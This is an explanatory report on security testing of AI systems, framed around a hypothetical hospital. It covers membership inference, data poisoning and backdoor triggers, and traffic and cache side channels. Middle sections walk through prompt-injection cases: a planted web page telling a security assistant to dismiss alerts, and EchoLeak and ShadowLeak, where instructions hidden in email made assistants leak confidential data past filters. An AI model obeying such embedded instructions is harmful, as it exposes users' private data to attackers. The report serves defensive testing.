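In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a sharp increase in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to secure their own software. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence about Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It concluded that the model was much better than its predecessors at exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The evidence did not clearly show how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

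Finding flaws belongs to the discovery phase of a penetration test, while exploiting them belongs to the attack phase, which has always required scarce experts. An agent that is good at exploitation could test every possible weakness on a scanner's list and show which ones are real. It would need the same written limits as a human tester, since it could crash a live server just as easily.

Criminals can use similar tools. Lumelsky and Elbaz concluded from the comments and structure of the attackers' code that a language model had written some of it. Microsoft noticed similar features, such as careful error handling and explanatory comments, in code from its own cases, but did not conclude who or what had written it. Tidy code is weak evidence that a language model was used, because human programmers write it too.

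The timing of tests matters more when attackers exploit flaws faster. In 2008 Scarfone and colleagues suggested that one penetration test a year might be enough, given the cost, with cheaper scans in between. Attackers began exploiting the MLflow flaw within hours, so a hospital that relied on an annual test could have been exposed for months before the next.

An annual test can still reduce the harm from flaws that nobody has discovered yet. A tester who examined the hospital's MLflow server a year earlier could not have looked up CVE-2026-64849, but could have reported that the server required no login, was reachable from the internet and held credentials that gave access to the patient store. Fixing the first two problems would have kept most outsiders from using the flaw, and fixing the third would have limited what an attacker could steal.

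## What do tests in a single category miss?

Suppose the hospital hires three suppliers to test its scan-sorting service, one for each kind of test, and all three send back reassuring reports.

The adversarial-example tester worked through an outside clinic's API account. Robust accuracy was 91% under Square Attack with at most 1,000 queries per scan. The privacy tester saw only the model's confidence scores and identified 0.5% of training records at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The penetration tester found one weakness: an ordinary radiologist's account could open a settings file on the experiment tracker. Under the agreed rules, the tester had to stop at proof of access, so they copied the first line of the file and rated the weakness "low".

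### How one password undoes two reports

Further down, the same file contains a password for the model registry. Anyone with the password can download the scan model and study it on their own computer.

An attacker with the weights can compute gradients and run PGD for as long as they like, without meeting the API's query limit or appearing in its logs. The hospital would see only one request, containing the finished adversarial scan. The 91% figure does not apply to this attacker. An ordinary model without defences scores 0.0% on the RobustBench leaderboard, and the hospital's model may do no better. The privacy result does not apply either, because the attacker can now examine the model's gradients and internal values as well as its scores.

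Neither report contains a mistake. Both testers assumed that attackers could not get the weights, but neither had the job of checking. The penetration tester could have checked, but had no reason to connect a password in a settings file with robust accuracy. Even a tester who downloaded the model might have reported only the theft of valuable software.

An attacker can obtain a model through flaws like those in the previous section, but does not always need to break in. Cylance's customers had its model on their own machines, and an attacker with an API account for a model can train a copy on its answers. OWASP notes that a replica of a stolen model can help an attacker craft adversarial inputs. An exact copy works better than an approximate one. In the Gmail experiments, attacks succeeded far less often against a retrained version of the model than against the known one. The difference is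 probably larger for privacy attacks, because a copy built from answers was not trained on the patients' scans.

| Test | Assumption behind the good result | What could make it false | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial-example | The attacker does not have the weights | A leaked registry password, an old backup, a supplier's copy on a customer's machine | Penetration tester |
| Adversarial-example | The attacker can send only 1,000 queries per scan | Several accounts, or a copy of the model to practise on | Penetration tester, with the API's engineers |
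| Privacy | The attacker sees only confidence scores | Access to the weights, or to logs with more detailed outputs | Penetration tester |
| Privacy | The attacker cannot alter the training data | A contractor's account, or a tampered model used as a starting point | Penetration tester for the access; privacy tester for its effect |
| Penetration | Reading one settings file does little harm | A working password in the file | Penetration tester, if the rules allow trying it |
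| Penetration | Nobody can do serious harm without breaking into a server | Crafted scans or letters sent through the normal interface | Adversarial-example or prompt-injection tester |
| All three | Encrypted traffic and response times reveal nothing useful | Side channels | Often nobody, unless the hospital assigns the job |

### Attacks that strengthen one another

Attackers can also combine methods against the model itself. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to improve membership inference.

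A model tends to be more confident about images it trained on, so an attacker usually has to change them more to switch the label. The size of that change is therefore a clue to whether an image was in the training data. In the black-box version of the attack, the attacker trains a shadow model, runs Square Attack on images that were in its training data and images that were not, and records the ℓ2 size of the change that switched each label. The attacker then trains a classifier to recognise training images from this distance and the model's usual scores.

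On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a common image network, adding the distance raised membership inference accuracy from 0.664 to 0.851. The target model classified 89.6% of its training images correctly but only 67.7% of new ones, a gap that makes any membership attack easier. The attacker could query the model and see its scores, and had images from the same source as the training data. The shadow model usually had the same architecture as the target. Square Attack needs many queries per image, so a strict query limit would make this attack harder.

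Accuracy is a poor measure of this kind of attack, as earlier sections explained. Liu and colleagues also report the share of members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate, and these figures lead to a different conclusion:

| What the attacker has | Members found without the distance | Members found with the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and similar images | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Scores and part of the real training data | 0.4% | 7.3% |
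| Weights and similar images | 0.3% | 87.9% |
| Weights and part of the real training data | 0.9% | 86.8% |
| Scores, similar images and many shadow models (LiRA) | 12.0% | 14.4% |

The first row shows the attack behind the 0.851 figure, in which the distance barely helps an attacker who needs to be sure that a record is a member. An attacker who has the weights can measure the distance with PGD instead, which raises the share of members found to 87.9%. If the hospital's model behaved the same way, the leaked registry password would turn a minor privacy problem into a severe one.

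Other researchers should repeat the 87.9% result before anyone relies on it. One extra number per image produced the whole increase, and the same idea added only 2.4 points to LiRA, normally a much stronger attack. LiRA's 12.0% shows that the other attacks in the table were weak to begin with. The same caution applies to another combination in the paper, where the attribute inference score rose from 0.500, no better than guessing, to 0.894 after the attacker estimated how common the attribute was in the training data. Much of that gain came from correcting a badly balanced set of examples.

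The researchers also report that combined attacks can partly get around differential privacy. But they used values of ε between 10 and 50, which are too large to limit the true-positive rate at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A small ε would limit combined attacks too.

Liu and colleagues left out attacks on training data because they thought it too strong to assume that an attacker could interfere with training. The hospital has already given a contractor that access. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues showed that someone who can add training records can make a model reveal more about other people's records. To target one patient, the attacker adds a few copies of that patient's scan with the wrong label. If the correctly labelled scan is also in the training data, the model has to fit it despite the mislabelled copies, which makes its presence easier to detect. Poisoning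 less than 0.1% of the training data made inference attacks 10 to 100 times as effective.

*Privacy Backdoors* (2024), a later paper cited by Liu and colleagues, describes an earlier point of attack: poisoning a pre-trained model, the kind many engineers download as a starting point, to strengthen membership inference. The hospital could therefore be exposed even if nobody tampered with its own data store.

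A privacy test on a model trained on clean data would not detect this risk. A penetration tester might notice that the contractor can write to the data store, but would probably report it as a threat to label accuracy and not to patient confidentiality.

### When nobody has broken in

An attacker can also do harm without the registry password. An outside clinic could submit an altered scan through its normal account and get an urgent case ranked as routine. Every login would be valid and every server would work as designed, so a conventional penetration test would not reveal the problem.

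*Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this should count as penetration. Under the paper's definition, an attacker has penetrated an AI system if they can realistically make its "AI-governed behavior" defeat at least one operational objective. "AI-governed behavior" includes the model's outputs and any decisions or actions they shape. An operational objective is something the system must achieve even under attack, such as sending every probable brain bleed to a radiologist first. The definition also requires the tester to state a threat model.

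The main example is an assistant for a company's security team. It summarises alerts, looks up reports on known threats, recommends a severity rating for each incident and suggests a response. A person must approve any destructive action. The objective is to prevent the assistant from downgrading, closing or leaving out a serious incident without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

The attacker has no account and cannot change the model, but can write material that the assistant reads, such as file names, email headers and web pages. The attacker sets up a web page that looks like a software-update notice and includes text telling automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms. If the assistant follows this instruction, a real intrusion may go unnoticed, even though the attacker has not broken into the assistant or its servers.

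Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe how to test for this but report no measurements. The tester first decides what will count as a failure, then runs the assistant without the planted text to check that it normally escalates the incident. The tester then adds the text and repeats the run many times, because the answers vary. The runs without the text are needed to estimate how many failures the attack caused. If the assistant fails to escalate the incident in 1 of 50 normal runs and 15 of 50 runs with the text, the attack probably caused about 14 of those 15 failures.

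The definition leaves out ordinary mistakes. If the scan model misranks an unusual scan with no attacker involved, the hospital has a quality problem. An attack also doesn't count if it requires access that the threat model rules out, or if the model's error doesn't affect an objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the term "behavioral susceptibility" for cases where an attacker can influence the system but has not yet made it violate an objective.

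Even so, the definition can be too broad. Phishers who blur a logo sometimes get past a detector, and if the objective is to block every phishing page, one success would count as penetration. No detector is perfect, so every detector would fail and its owner would learn nothing from the test. An objective with a threshold, such as blocking 95% of pages that attackers have tried to disguise, avoids this problem, and the paper allows such thresholds. But then the finding depends heavily on who sets the threshold. Allahbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that objectives are difficult to specify and "partly normative".

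A harder case is a clinic that exaggerates a patient's symptoms in a referral letter, which the hospital's language model then summarises accurately. The patient moves ahead of sicker people, so the clinic has deliberately used the AI's output to defeat the objective of fair ranking. Under the definition, this seems to count as penetration of the AI system, even though a careful human reader would have made the same mistake. Testers could exclude such cases by asking whether a competent person with the same information would also have been deceived.

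The definition is also too narrow to cover all conventional penetration, which it is supposed to include as a special case. A thief who uses a stolen password to copy the patient store has not changed anything the AI does, so the theft does not fit the wording. Membership inference also fits poorly, because the model answers each query normally while the attacker learns something private. The hospital could fix part of this by making confidentiality an objective, but it should use the definition alongside the conventional one, not in place of it.

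### From a hidden instruction to stolen data

A misled model can also give an attacker the kind of access a penetration tester looks for. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their email and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed the attack in *EchoLeak*, using the account of the Aim Security researchers who discovered it.

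The attacker could not use Copilot and had no account at the victim's company, but sent an email containing instructions for Copilot, worded like an ordinary business request. When an employee later asked Copilot about an internal matter, it could retrieve the email along with confidential documents and follow the instructions. It then placed confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

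Microsoft had defences against several of these steps. One program looked for prompt injection, another removed outside links from answers, and the browser loaded images only from approved sites. Aim Security's researchers found a way past all three, and got around the image restriction by going through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

Aim Security built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies published details in June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave it a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

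Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from an AI system in use. That claim needs some qualification, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw in Copilot, which a researcher found in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. The earlier attack also began with an email and collected data from the victim's inbox, but the victim had to click a link to send the data out. EchoLeak needed no click, though the victim still had to ask Copilot a question.

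A specialist in either field could have missed the danger. A penetration tester would have found that Copilot was allowed to read the documents and the browser to contact the Microsoft service. The tester might also have noticed that this service would fetch outside addresses, a weakness related to server-side request forgery, but would not have seen how secrets could reach it. A prompt-injection tester who read only the text of Copilot's answers might have seen a normal reply with a broken image.

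A similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, called ShadowLeak, left even less evidence for a company to find. Hidden text in an email instructed the agent to search the user's Gmail inbox and then visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so it might not appear in the records of the user's browser or the company's computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that the attack worked every time the researchers tested it.

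The same kind of attack could work at the hospital if its letter-summarising model could search patient records and display images from the web. Blocking outside images would stop the model from leaking records that way, even if it followed a hidden instruction. This would be more reliable than a filter for suspicious text, because adaptive attackers have broken most such filters.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

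Some leaks happen even when no one has fooled the model and the server works correctly. Most language-model services send each reply a few tokens at a time so that the user can start reading before it is finished. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each encrypted message reveals the length of its contents. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or someone on the same café Wi-Fi, can record these sizes and the time between messages.

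In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether encrypted traffic alone is enough to identify the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering conversations from the traffic. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure that reaches 100% when every money-laundering conversation ranks above every unrelated one.

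The researchers also estimated what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were on the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 5% to 20% of these conversations with no false alarms. The data can't rule out false alarms, however, because a classifier that raised none on all 11,716 unrelated questions could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 0.026%. With 10,000 other conversations for each target one, that would mean about 2.6 false alarms for every 0.2 correct detections, so only 7% of the flagged conversations might be on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or advise reading these projections cautiously. But even a 7% hit rate would greatly narrow the search for a government looking for people to investigate.

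The results predate defences that OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced between August and October 2025. Some other providers declined or did not reply. One defence adds random text to each message to disguise its length. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or think the remaining risk is probably not practical to exploit with current methods, though better attacks could change that.

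In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) extended this work to other secrets. From encrypted traffic, they identified which of ten models was answering (97.7% accuracy), which of six categories a question belonged to (76.7%), and which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on (up to 90.7%). An eavesdropper facing real users would probably do worse, because the researchers ran the models themselves, used only 60 different questions, and had labelled examples of every model, category and kind of task.

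### Shared caches and filters

A language-model server can cache its work on the beginning of a prompt and reuse it when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. If strangers share the cache, an attacker can guess the beginning of someone else's prompt, send it and measure the delay. A fast reply suggests that another person recently sent the same text.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, looked for such sharing at 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent a long random prompt from one account, then a prompt with the same first 95% from another. They compared 250 response times for these partly repeated prompts with 250 for entirely new ones. Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all their users. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the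 results to them. The timings also suggested that one of OpenAI's embedding models had an undisclosed design, so caching can leak confidential information about a provider as well as its users.

Providers have since restricted sharing to a single account. Sun and Xiao (2026) point out in *Isonomy* that this does not protect people who use the same account. If every department in the hospital reaches a language model through one gateway and one account, a stolen key could let an outsider test what doctors have recently sent, while the hospital might think the thief could only run up a bill. The thief would still have to guess the beginning of a prompt exactly, so a standard form with one unknown name is a more realistic target than a doctor's free-form notes.

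Delaying fast replies may not be enough to stop an attacker from detecting cached prompts. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) explain that a reused prompt also shortens the wait for every request behind it in the queue. An attacker can therefore surround a guess with small requests of their own and time those instead. On a single vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, one guess detected a cached text of 256 tokens or more with an advantage of at least 0.98.

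This attack may not work on large commercial services. In the *Isonomy* experiments, Sun and Xiao sent very long prompts to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and found no effect on the timing of other small requests beyond measurement noise. A hospital that runs its own server is closer to the laboratory case, and *Where the Savings Go* recommends a separate cache for each group of users who should not see one another's data.

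Filters around a model can leak information too. Suppose the hospital's language model has a filter that blocks any reply copied from its training letters. An attacker who suspects that a certain letter was in the training data can ask the model to repeat a passage from it. If the filter blocks the reply, the attacker learns that the letter was in the training data, even if the model never memorised it. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues demonstrated attacks of this kind in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023), and reconstructed secret keys that the model had not memorised. A privacy tester who queried the model without the filter would miss the leak, and a penetration tester would see a filter working as intended.

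## Can a defence against one kind of attack make another easier?

A defence against one attack can expose information about a model's training data. A filter that blocks copied text, for example, can reveal what the model was trained on. Changes to training can also do this. Suppose the hospital's engineers learn that a thief could download the scan model, so they retrain it on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. The retrained model may reveal more about whose scans it was trained on.

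### Robust models reveal more about membership

In *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) measured this effect by running membership inference on ordinary models and on models trained with six defences. Three of the defences, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, train the model on attacked images. The other three train it on calculated worst-case bounds, so that a verifier can later prove some predictions safe. The researchers used face photographs of 38 people (Yale Face), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10.

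They report the attacker's advantage, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With equal numbers of members and non-members, this works out as:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 50%)

| Images | Advantage, ordinary model | Advantage, most exposed defended model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yale Face | 11.70% | 52.10% | 4.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 14.24% | 28.98% | 2.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.86% | 51.34% | 3.5 |

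The often-quoted factor of 4.5 comes from one defence, based on bound propagation, tested on the smallest dataset, which had 1,900 training photographs. The highest factor for a defence that trains on attacked images was 3.5.

Two CIFAR-10 models show how the leak arises. The ordinary model correctly classified 100% of its training images and 95% of new ones, while the robust model correctly classified 99% and 87%. If an attacker guesses that an image was in the training set whenever the model classifies it correctly, the attacker's advantage equals the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new images. That gap is 5 points for the ordinary model and 12 for the robust one.

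Attacking the images first widens the gap. Under PGD, the robust model still gave the correct label for 96% of its training images but only 47% of new ones. An attacker could run PGD on a record and answer "member" if the model still labels it correctly, for an advantage of about 49 percentage points. Adversarial training teaches the model to keep its answer the same when a training image changes slightly, but this only partly carries over to images the model has never seen.

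For Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the table's figures for the defended models come from a refinement of this attack that uses the model's confidence after PGD has altered the image. The Yale Face figure comes from a different attack, which uses the lowest confidence that the verifier's bounds allow. An outside clinic without the weights would lose little accuracy on CIFAR-10, where using confidence scores for unaltered images was 74.89% accurate, compared with 75.67% after PGD.

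Song and colleagues also found that the leak grew with the strength of the defence. Attack accuracy was 66.54% for a model trained with a budget of 2/255, 72.43% at 4/255 and 75.67% at 8/255. This is good evidence that adversarial training causes the leak, but not that robustness itself causes it, because accuracy on new images also fell, from 93.74% to 87.25%.

The exceptions suggest that the extra leakage comes from memorisation. On Fashion-MNIST, models trained with the three defences based on bounds leaked less than the ordinary model, but they classified fewer than 90% of their training images correctly. The researchers suspected that these networks were too small to memorise anything under such strict training. When they tried one of the defences on a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, which a network could fit more easily, attack accuracy was as high as 78.50%, compared with 71.50%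 for the ordinary model.

### Is robustness or overfitting to blame?

Hayes (2020), in *Trade-offs between membership privacy & adversarially robust learning*, proved for a very simple setting that robust training can raise or lower the risk. The setting has two classes, and every feature has mean +μ in one and −μ in the other, with standard deviation σ. Hayes measured the risk as the gap between the model's loss on training records and its loss on new ones.

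If the budget ε is smaller than μ, the attack removes part of the useful signal from each feature, which leaves chance patterns in the training sample with more influence. The robust model then has the larger gap once the number of training records n is big enough:

n > (σ² / 2με) × log((μ + ε) / (μ − ε))

When ε is half of μ, this takes only 2 records if σ equals μ, and 110 if σ is ten times μ. When ε is 2μ, the robust model always has the smaller gap. But a change of 2μ turns an average record of one class into an average record of the other, so a good model should change its prediction. Hayes concedes that such records should have a different label.

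The experiments on CIFAR-10 are more realistic. With 200 to 500 training images and a perturbation budget of 8/255, robust models resisted membership inference better than ordinary ones. Both leaked less as the training set grew, but the ordinary models improved faster. More data would therefore protect the hospital's patients, even though it could make adversarial training look worse relative to ordinary training.

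These studies measured average accuracy, which says little about how many patients an attacker could identify with confidence. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Privacy Effect of Data Enhancement via the Lens of Memorization*, repeated the comparison with LiRA, training 128 models for each method:

| Training | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Members found at 0.1% FPR, CIFAR-100 |
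|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8% | 8.20% | 70.3% | 34.17% |
| PGD adversarial training | 82.2% | 23.78% | 51.3% | 68.63% |
| TRADES | 80.0% | 17.88% | 49.0% | 60.23% |
| AWP | 82.6% | 10.58% | 54.4% | 39.92% |
| TRADES with AWP | 80.5% | 12.43% | 51.3% | 57.51% |

TRADES penalises differences between a model's outputs on the original and the attacked image. AWP perturbs both the images and the model's weights during training, which makes it harder for training to produce weights tuned to particular images.

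Every robust model still leaked more than the ordinary one under the stronger test, which confirms the original finding. But the size of the leak depends heavily on the training method. On CIFAR-10, AWP brought the leak most of the way back to the ordinary model's level, with no loss of test accuracy compared with PGD training. It also fitted the training images less closely, classifying 93.2% of them correctly instead of 99.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that, among adversarially trained models, more robustness need not mean less privacy.

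However, narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy does not reliably reduce membership leakage. On CIFAR-100, label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less certain of every label, raised test accuracy from 70.3% to 72.2% but also raised the share of training images the attack identified from 34.17% to 39.21%. Deliberately mislabelling some images cut that share to 19.53%. Across the augmentation methods on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the accuracy gap and membership leakage was 0.708 when leakage was measured with an older attack and 0.221 when it was measured with LiRA.

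A model can memorise a few unusual records while doing well on new data. *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* (Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that models can expose a small subset of their training data even when they do not overfit. A hospital whose model is about as accurate on the scans it was trained on and on new ones could still be exposing its rarest cases.

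### What privacy defences do to robustness

Differentially private training limits each record's influence, so it makes membership inference harder. Researchers disagree about what it does to adversarial examples.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (Boenisch and colleagues, 2021) suggests that models trained with differential privacy may be easier to fool, and that gradient masking can hide this from a tester. To get round the masking, the researchers crafted adversarial examples on one model and tried them on another. The examples transferred better from ordinary models to private ones than the other way round. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) gives a bound on the loss under attack that also suggests the added noise does harm, though a bound on small networks is weaker evidence than a measurement on large ones.

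*Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2020) reports that private training made models less robust in some cases and more robust in others, and that privacy and robustness did not conflict when the noise was large. Bu and Zhang (2022), in *Differentially Private Optimizers Can Learn Adversarially Robust Models*, found private models that were at least as robust as ordinary ones. In their experiments, robustness depended mainly on the learning rate and the cap on each record's influence, and less on the privacy budget. The settings that gave the best accuracy differed from those that gave the best robustness. This could explain much of the disagreement, because a team that tuned its private models for accuracy could find them fragile while a team using other settings found them robust.

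Even the favourable results don't mean that private training can replace adversarial training, because they compare private models with ordinary ones, which have almost no robustness.

Adversarial training is difficult to combine with private training. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), adversarial training makes several altered copies of each record, so engineers have to work out how much of the privacy budget each copy uses. The copies also make private training, which is already slow, need much more time and memory.

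The drawback seems clearer for defences against model inversion. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* ran AutoAttack on models with such defences and found a trade-off between privacy and robustness. It attributes this to the protected models' reliance on non-robust features, which are patterns that a tiny change can disrupt. An attacker who reconstructs an image from these patterns gets one that the model recognises but a person may not.

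*Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* shows that earlier tests missed this because their attacks were too weak. Simple changes to the attack recovered training images of faces at 1.16 to 6.59 times the rate measured by standard tests, with the largest increases for the defences with the strongest reported privacy. Under the improved attacks, leakage correlated closely with robustness across many kinds of training. If this holds for medical images, adversarial training could make it easier to reconstruct images of the hospital's patients, as well as to identify which patients were in the training data.

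### Can anyone predict these side effects?

In *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2024) tried to explain such results with two causes, overfitting and memorisation. They measure overfitting over a whole dataset, as the gap between training and test accuracy. They measure memorisation for a single record, as the increase in the probability that the model gets that record right when the record is included in its training data.

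They list factors that affect either cause, such as the size of the training set, the size of the model, and how differently the model behaves on training records and new ones. For each factor, they note whether it rises or falls with a defence and with a risk. The defence should increase the risk if the factor moves in the same direction with both, and reduce it if the directions are opposite.

Predicting whether a defence will make another attack easier takes judgement, as adversarial training and membership inference show. Of the six factors that link them, two suggest that adversarial training raises the risk of membership inference, because it widens the difference between the model's behaviour on training records and on new ones, and because it requires a larger model. The other four suggest a lower risk, including the greater distance between training records and the boundary where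 the label changes. Simply counting the factors would therefore wrongly predict a lower risk. Duddu and colleagues correctly predict a higher one by treating the difference in behaviour as dominant, because inference attacks exploit it directly.

The method agrees with most published results, but this is a weak check because the researchers drew the factors from much of the same literature. They also tested two new predictions, which they chose because they already had the code:

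- They predicted that training a model to treat groups equally would make its input records harder to reconstruct. On census data with ten attributes, the attacker's reconstruction error rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With 20 or 30 attributes there was no real difference, as they had expected.
- They predicted that publishing explanations of a model's answers would reveal the make-up of its training data. From explanations alone, an attacker could tell whether 50% or 10% of the training records were women with up to 81% accuracy when the model used 15 attributes. With 35 attributes, the same method did no better than guessing.

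Both predictions held, but the second test compared the attacker with random guessing, not with someone who sees only the model's ordinary answers. It therefore shows that explanations leak information, but not that publishing them reveals anything beyond what the ordinary answers already do. The researchers also say their framework shows correlation, not causation.

If a hospital deletes the scans of the patients most exposed to privacy attacks and retrains its model, other patients can become more exposed than before. Earlier experiments described in the survey found that the retrained model memorised other records instead.

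### What Amulet measured

*AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for directly measuring the side effects of defences. Its attacks, defences and metrics share an interface, so a tester can apply one defence and then run attacks it was not designed to stop.

The first experiments tested pairs of defences and attacks that the survey had left open or only partly explained. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on attribute inference. On census data, the attacker's accuracy at guessing a person's race rose from 58.6% to 60.6% at the largest budget. On face photographs it rose and then fell, but those models were not very robust. Removing up to 40% of the training records as outliers lowered the census model's accuracy by 7 points, but an attacker could copy the model as faithfully as before.

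Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make a model easier to copy, but their comparison with undefended models doesn't show this. Copies often agreed with the original more closely as the training budget rose. On census data, however, copies of adversarially trained models agreed with the original on 95.3% to 98.3% of inputs, while copies of undefended models in the outlier experiment agreed on 99.1%. The two experiments may not be fully comparable.

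The clearest result concerns a defence that helped against a second attack. The researchers planted a backdoor in a language model with 3 billion parameters that judged whether sentences were positive or negative. They inserted the meaningless word "cf" into some of the 67,349 training sentences and gave those sentences a label of their choice. These are the shares of test sentences containing "cf" that got the attacker's label:

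| Poisoned sentences | Ordinary training | Private training, ε = 8 | Private training, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

The protection weakens when many poisoned records push the model in the same direction, as it does with copies of a record. The protection observed against 67 poisoned sentences is much better than the mathematical guarantee, which would allow even five poisoned records at ε = 1 to multiply the attacker's success rate by about 148, enough to raise it from 1% to 100%. The hospital could therefore hope that private training would weaken a contractor's small backdoor, but could not count on it. With 67 poisoned sentences, private training at ε = 1 also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 6 points.

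Private training would have looked like an excellent defence against backdoors to a tester who tried only 67 poisoned sentences, but useless to one who tried only 3,367. Amulet cannot yet test two training-time defences together, such as adversarial and private training, so engineers who combine them must build their own test.

### What to test again after adding a defence

Predictions can suggest where to look, but the direction of an effect often depends on the data, the model and the settings. The hospital should therefore repeat these tests on the model it intends to use:

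| Change to the system | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Membership inference, on both original and attacked records; model inversion |
| Differentially private training | Robust accuracy, including an attack without gradients and examples transferred from an ordinary model |
| Defence against model inversion | Robust accuracy; inversion with an attack adapted to the defence |
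| Removal of outliers or exposed records | Membership inference on the records that remain |
| Explanations shown with each answer | Membership inference and reconstruction by an attacker who sees the explanations |

The tester cannot reuse old shadow models for the new membership test, because the defence has to be applied to every shadow model. With ten-step adversarial training, this can multiply the computation needed for an already demanding test several times over. A tester who has enough computing power for only a few shadow models should say so in the report, because a weak attack could miss a privacy leak caused by the defence.

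The penetration tester should also check whether a thief could download earlier versions of a model. The hospital's registry keeps numbered versions, and replacing the model in use does not remove the earlier ones. If a thief could still download the old model, a new one with strong privacy would do little for patients whose scans trained both.

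## How can the three kinds of test be combined in one assessment?

An old model left in the registry is relevant to all three testers, but the hospital will see the whole risk only if someone combines their results.

A combined assessment can follow OWASP's procedure, in which testers set goals and scope, study the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, plan fixes and test again. OWASP leaves ordinary penetration testing to other manuals, but advises combining it with attacks on the model when a system includes AI agents or retrieves documents. Combining them also makes sense for the scan model.

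OWASP also recommends a check that involves no attack. The hospital runs the model on a fixed set of scans with known answers and looks for a lasting change in its behaviour, which could indicate poisoning. This would detect the damage if a contractor had ruined the model for everyone. It would probably miss a backdoor that responds to a mark in the corner of a scan, because none of the fixed scans has that mark.

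### From a list of harms to a test plan

The hospital should list the harms it wants to prevent before anyone chooses an attack. Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products before release, gives similar advice in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025). The paper's first lesson is to start from what a system can do and where people use it.

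| Harm | Who could cause it, and with what access | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A probable brain bleed drops down the list | Anyone with an API account or a copy of the model | Adversarial examples that turn "urgent" into "routine" |
| A clinic's patients jump the queue | The clinic, through its normal account | Adversarial examples that turn "routine" into "urgent" |
| An outsider learns whose scans trained the model | Anyone who can see confidence scores or weights | Membership inference at a low false-positive rate |
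| The letter summariser leaks patient records | Anyone who can send the hospital a letter | Prompt injection through the real mail intake |
| A thief copies the patient store or the model | An outsider, or an employee with an ordinary account | Penetration test |
| A contractor plants a backdoor | Someone who can write to the data store | Penetration test of the access, then training on a poisoned copy of the data |
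| Radiologists lose the sorted list | Anyone with an API account | Floods of requests and sponge examples |

The second row is easy to overlook because research on medical images naturally focuses on attacks that hide an emergency. But a clinic has a much more obvious motive to move its own patients up the queue. A model can be robust to attacks in one direction but not the other, so the tester should report the two results separately.

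Next, the hospital works out how much access each attacker has. For evasion, OWASP suggests trying a white-box attack first, then a black-box attack, then a transfer attack from a substitute model, and finally changes an expert guesses might work, such as rotating an image. Testers can stop as soon as they find an input that an attacker could really produce and that would do unacceptable harm. Otherwise they continue until they have spent as much effort as the likely attacker would.

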